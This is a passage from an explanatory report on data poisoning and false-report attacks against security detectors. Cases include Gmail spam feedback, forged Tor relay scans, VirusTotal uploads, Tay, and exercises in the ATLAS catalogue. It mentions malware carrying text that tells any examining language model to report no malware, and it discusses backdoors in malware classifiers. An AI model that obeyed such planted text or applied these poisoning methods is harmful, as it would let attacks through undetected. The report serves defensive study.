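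The harm is also less obvious than with a doctored printer installer, because a broken copy of ransomware still contains much of the ransomware's code, so calling it ransomware is only partly wrong. A classifier trained on such copies might learn to rely too much on features the rewriting tool left behind, but it might also become better at recognising rewritten copies.

Nobody has identified the uploader, and poisoning is only one possible motive. Someone testing whether rewritten ransomware could get past antivirus engines would have produced much the same burst of uploads, and a researcher or a curious student might have too. The evidence establishes that the uploads happened and that the vendors responded, but not that anyone tried to corrupt a model.

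### Mass false reports to Gmail

Google's experience is better evidence of intent. Gmail users can mark a message as spam or "not spam", and their reports help train the filter. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google recorded at least four large attempts to do this between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

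This is targeted label flipping against a deployed detector. The attackers used the ordinary reporting button, so they did not need to break into anything. Spammers profit if the filter learns that their messages are harmless, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for reports at that scale. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, does not say that any of the attempts changed what the filter let through. He also does not give the number of reports or accounts, so outsiders cannot estimate how close the attackers came.

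Bursztein recommends that no small group of users or addresses supply a large part of the training data. Suppose 100,000 honest users each report one message correctly, while 1,000 false accounts each submit 500 wrong reports. Five in every six reports are then wrong. If the operator uses no more than five reports from any account, the wrong reports fall to 5,000 out of 105,000, or just under 5 per cent. The limit makes the attack more expensive but does not prevent it, because the attacker can use more accounts, which Bursztein says criminals trade on underground forums.

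As a further check before putting a new filter into service, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same mail and examine where they disagree. They can also require the new version to classify a carefully chosen test set correctly. Like a coordinator's root dataset, the test set cannot reveal a change involving something it does not contain.

Attackers also abuse user feedback to cause false alarms. Bursztein says Google has seen people use it to get competitors' content penalised or to take revenge. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app. That attack affected a ranking, not a security detector, but it relied on the same weakness, which is that the system treats each account's opinion as independent evidence.

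### Forged scans in the name of Tor relays

In 2024 an attacker used other people's intrusion detection systems to produce false complaints about Tor, which hides its users' locations by passing their traffic through relays run by volunteers. The Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) explains that complaints began to arrive on 20 October about scans that seemed to come from Tor's servers. The attacker had sent the scans, using the addresses of Tor relays as the return address on its packets.

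The attacker also chose recipients likely to complain. According to Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024), the packets went mainly to honeypots and to networks whose detection systems send abuse reports, sometimes automatically. Hosting companies such as Hetzner and OVH passed the reports on to relay operators, suspended relays, or blocked addresses that Tor needs.

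Little evidence was enough to cause a complaint. In the forum thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, one operator describes a report, forwarded by Hetzner, that was based on nine forged connection attempts over two days. Osservatorio Nessuno describes complaints that alleged failed logins, but the forged packets only requested a connection, and a login attempt cannot begin until the connection is complete. Systems that waited for a completed connection before reporting an address would have ignored these packets.

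With help from the monitoring company GreyNoise and others, the Tor community traced the packets to their origin, which was shut down on 7 November. The attack took a few relays offline temporarily and did not affect Tor's users. The Tor Project thinks the aim was to get the relays onto blocklists. The choice of recipients makes that likely, but nobody has publicly confessed or named a culprit.

The campaign was not machine-learning poisoning, because it did not involve a learned model. It matters for threat feeds because the networks that complained were honest, so neither reputation scores nor agreement between reporters would have exposed the forgery.

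### Attacks and exercises in ATLAS

ATLAS separates incidents from exercises, in which researchers test a system. By July 2026 it contained 50 exercises and 18 incidents. Only two of the incidents involved poisoned training data: the VirusTotal case and Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Users coordinated to send Tay abusive messages, it began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The act, intent and effect are all clear in this case, but Tay was not a security system.

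Despite its name, a 2025 incident called "Poisoned Postmark MCP Server" involved malicious software rather than a model that had learned something false. The publisher of a tool that lets AI assistants send email released a version that secretly copied every message to an outside address.

Several of the exercises show that poisoning is feasible at a larger scale. In one, researchers looked at ten popular datasets made up of lists of web addresses and found that enough of the domains had expired for an attacker to buy them and replace some of the training examples. In a 2008 demonstration, Nelson, Joseph and colleagues made the spam filter SpamBayes useless by controlling 1 per cent of its training messages. They also found a way to stop a victim from receiving a particular email. These results are not evidence that a real attacker has done any of this.

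The absence of other incidents from ATLAS is weak evidence that none occurred. An attack is listed only if someone notices it, discloses it and brings it to the maintainers' attention. The catalogue omits the doctored files of 2013 and the attempts against Gmail, although Microsoft and Google had described them publicly.

### Are there federated detectors to attack?

The number of federated security detectors in service is unclear. Kuo and colleagues found limited adoption of federated learning between organisations generally, but a security vendor could train a detector across its customers' machines without publicising it, so more may be in service than are publicly known. The experiments on poisoning these detectors, including those on DÏoT, the oilfield sites and the hospital gateways, have used recorded data divided among simulated participants.

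Federated learning is in use, for example in Google's Gboard keyboard. But Gboard predicts words, so an attacker has much less reason to corrupt it than to make an intrusion detector miss attacks.

Most of the shared security systems known to be in wide use don't use federated learning. VirusTotal shares verdicts, CrowdSec shares a blocklist, and Gmail learns centrally from its users' reports. Attackers could reach VirusTotal by uploading a file and Gmail by opening an account. To send a poisoned update to a federation of banks, they would first have to break into a member bank or infect devices whose traffic that bank records.

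### Why so few cases have come to light

If few federated detectors are in service, that alone could explain why ATLAS contains no attack on one. Reports of backdoors in ordinary malware classifiers are also rare, and low deployment cannot explain that, because companies have been training those classifiers on files from outsiders for years.

Part of the reason may be that poisoning is hard to notice. The attacks that became public drew complaints or reports. Customers complained to Microsoft about their printers, Gmail received an enormous number of reports, and relay operators received complaints. A detector that has learned to ignore one botnet prompts no such response. Even Microsoft, which knew what to look for in 2013, could not decide whether six suspicious events were attacks.

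Companies also have reasons to stay silent about what they find. False alarms are expensive and embarrassing for an antivirus vendor, according to KrebsOnSecurity, and a detailed disclosure can make the attack easier to repeat. The antivirus companies discussed the incidents of 2012 and 2013 privately, although Microsoft also gave a public talk.

A low rate of disclosure could hide a fair number of attacks. Nobody knows the real rate, but assume for illustration that one successful poisoning in 20 becomes public and that each case is independent. The chance that ten attacks would all stay secret is then 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. With 40 attacks, it falls to 13 per cent. An empty record is therefore compatible with several attacks but harder to reconcile with many.

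Attackers may also have little need for poisoning, because evasion usually takes less effort. At least five of the 18 incidents in ATLAS involve attempts to fool a finished model. In one, two people in China defeated a tax office's face recognition and collected $77 million through false invoices. In another, phishing sites with altered logos got past the part of a detector that recognises brands, although other parts still caught them. A malware sample from 2025 contained text instructing any language model that examined it to report no malware. The text did not work on the models researchers tried, but adding it would have taken the malware's author almost no effort.

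Evasion also gives attackers faster feedback than poisoning does. Bursztein describes underground services that check a malicious file against all the antivirus products, and others that repackage it until none detects it. Some offer a warranty. A customer knows the result before using the file. Someone who poisons a classifier has to wait for it to retrain, and may never find out whether the poisoned examples were included.

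This explanation applies only to attackers who want a detector to miss something. An attacker who wants somebody else's harmless file or address blocked can't achieve that by disguising a malicious file, and has to corrupt the evidence or verdicts behind the block. The doctored antivirus files and the forged Tor scans both produced false alarms, which fits this reasoning. Gmail's spammers did want the filter to miss their messages, but reporting a message takes one click, so poisoning took very little effort.

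An audit of malware classifiers in service could help distinguish between the two remaining explanations. It should find almost no backdoors if attackers rarely bother with them because evasion is easier, but it should find some if attackers are succeeding unnoticed. A clean audit might not be conclusive, because the backdoors that protect a single malware family escaped the detection tools that Yang and colleagues tried.
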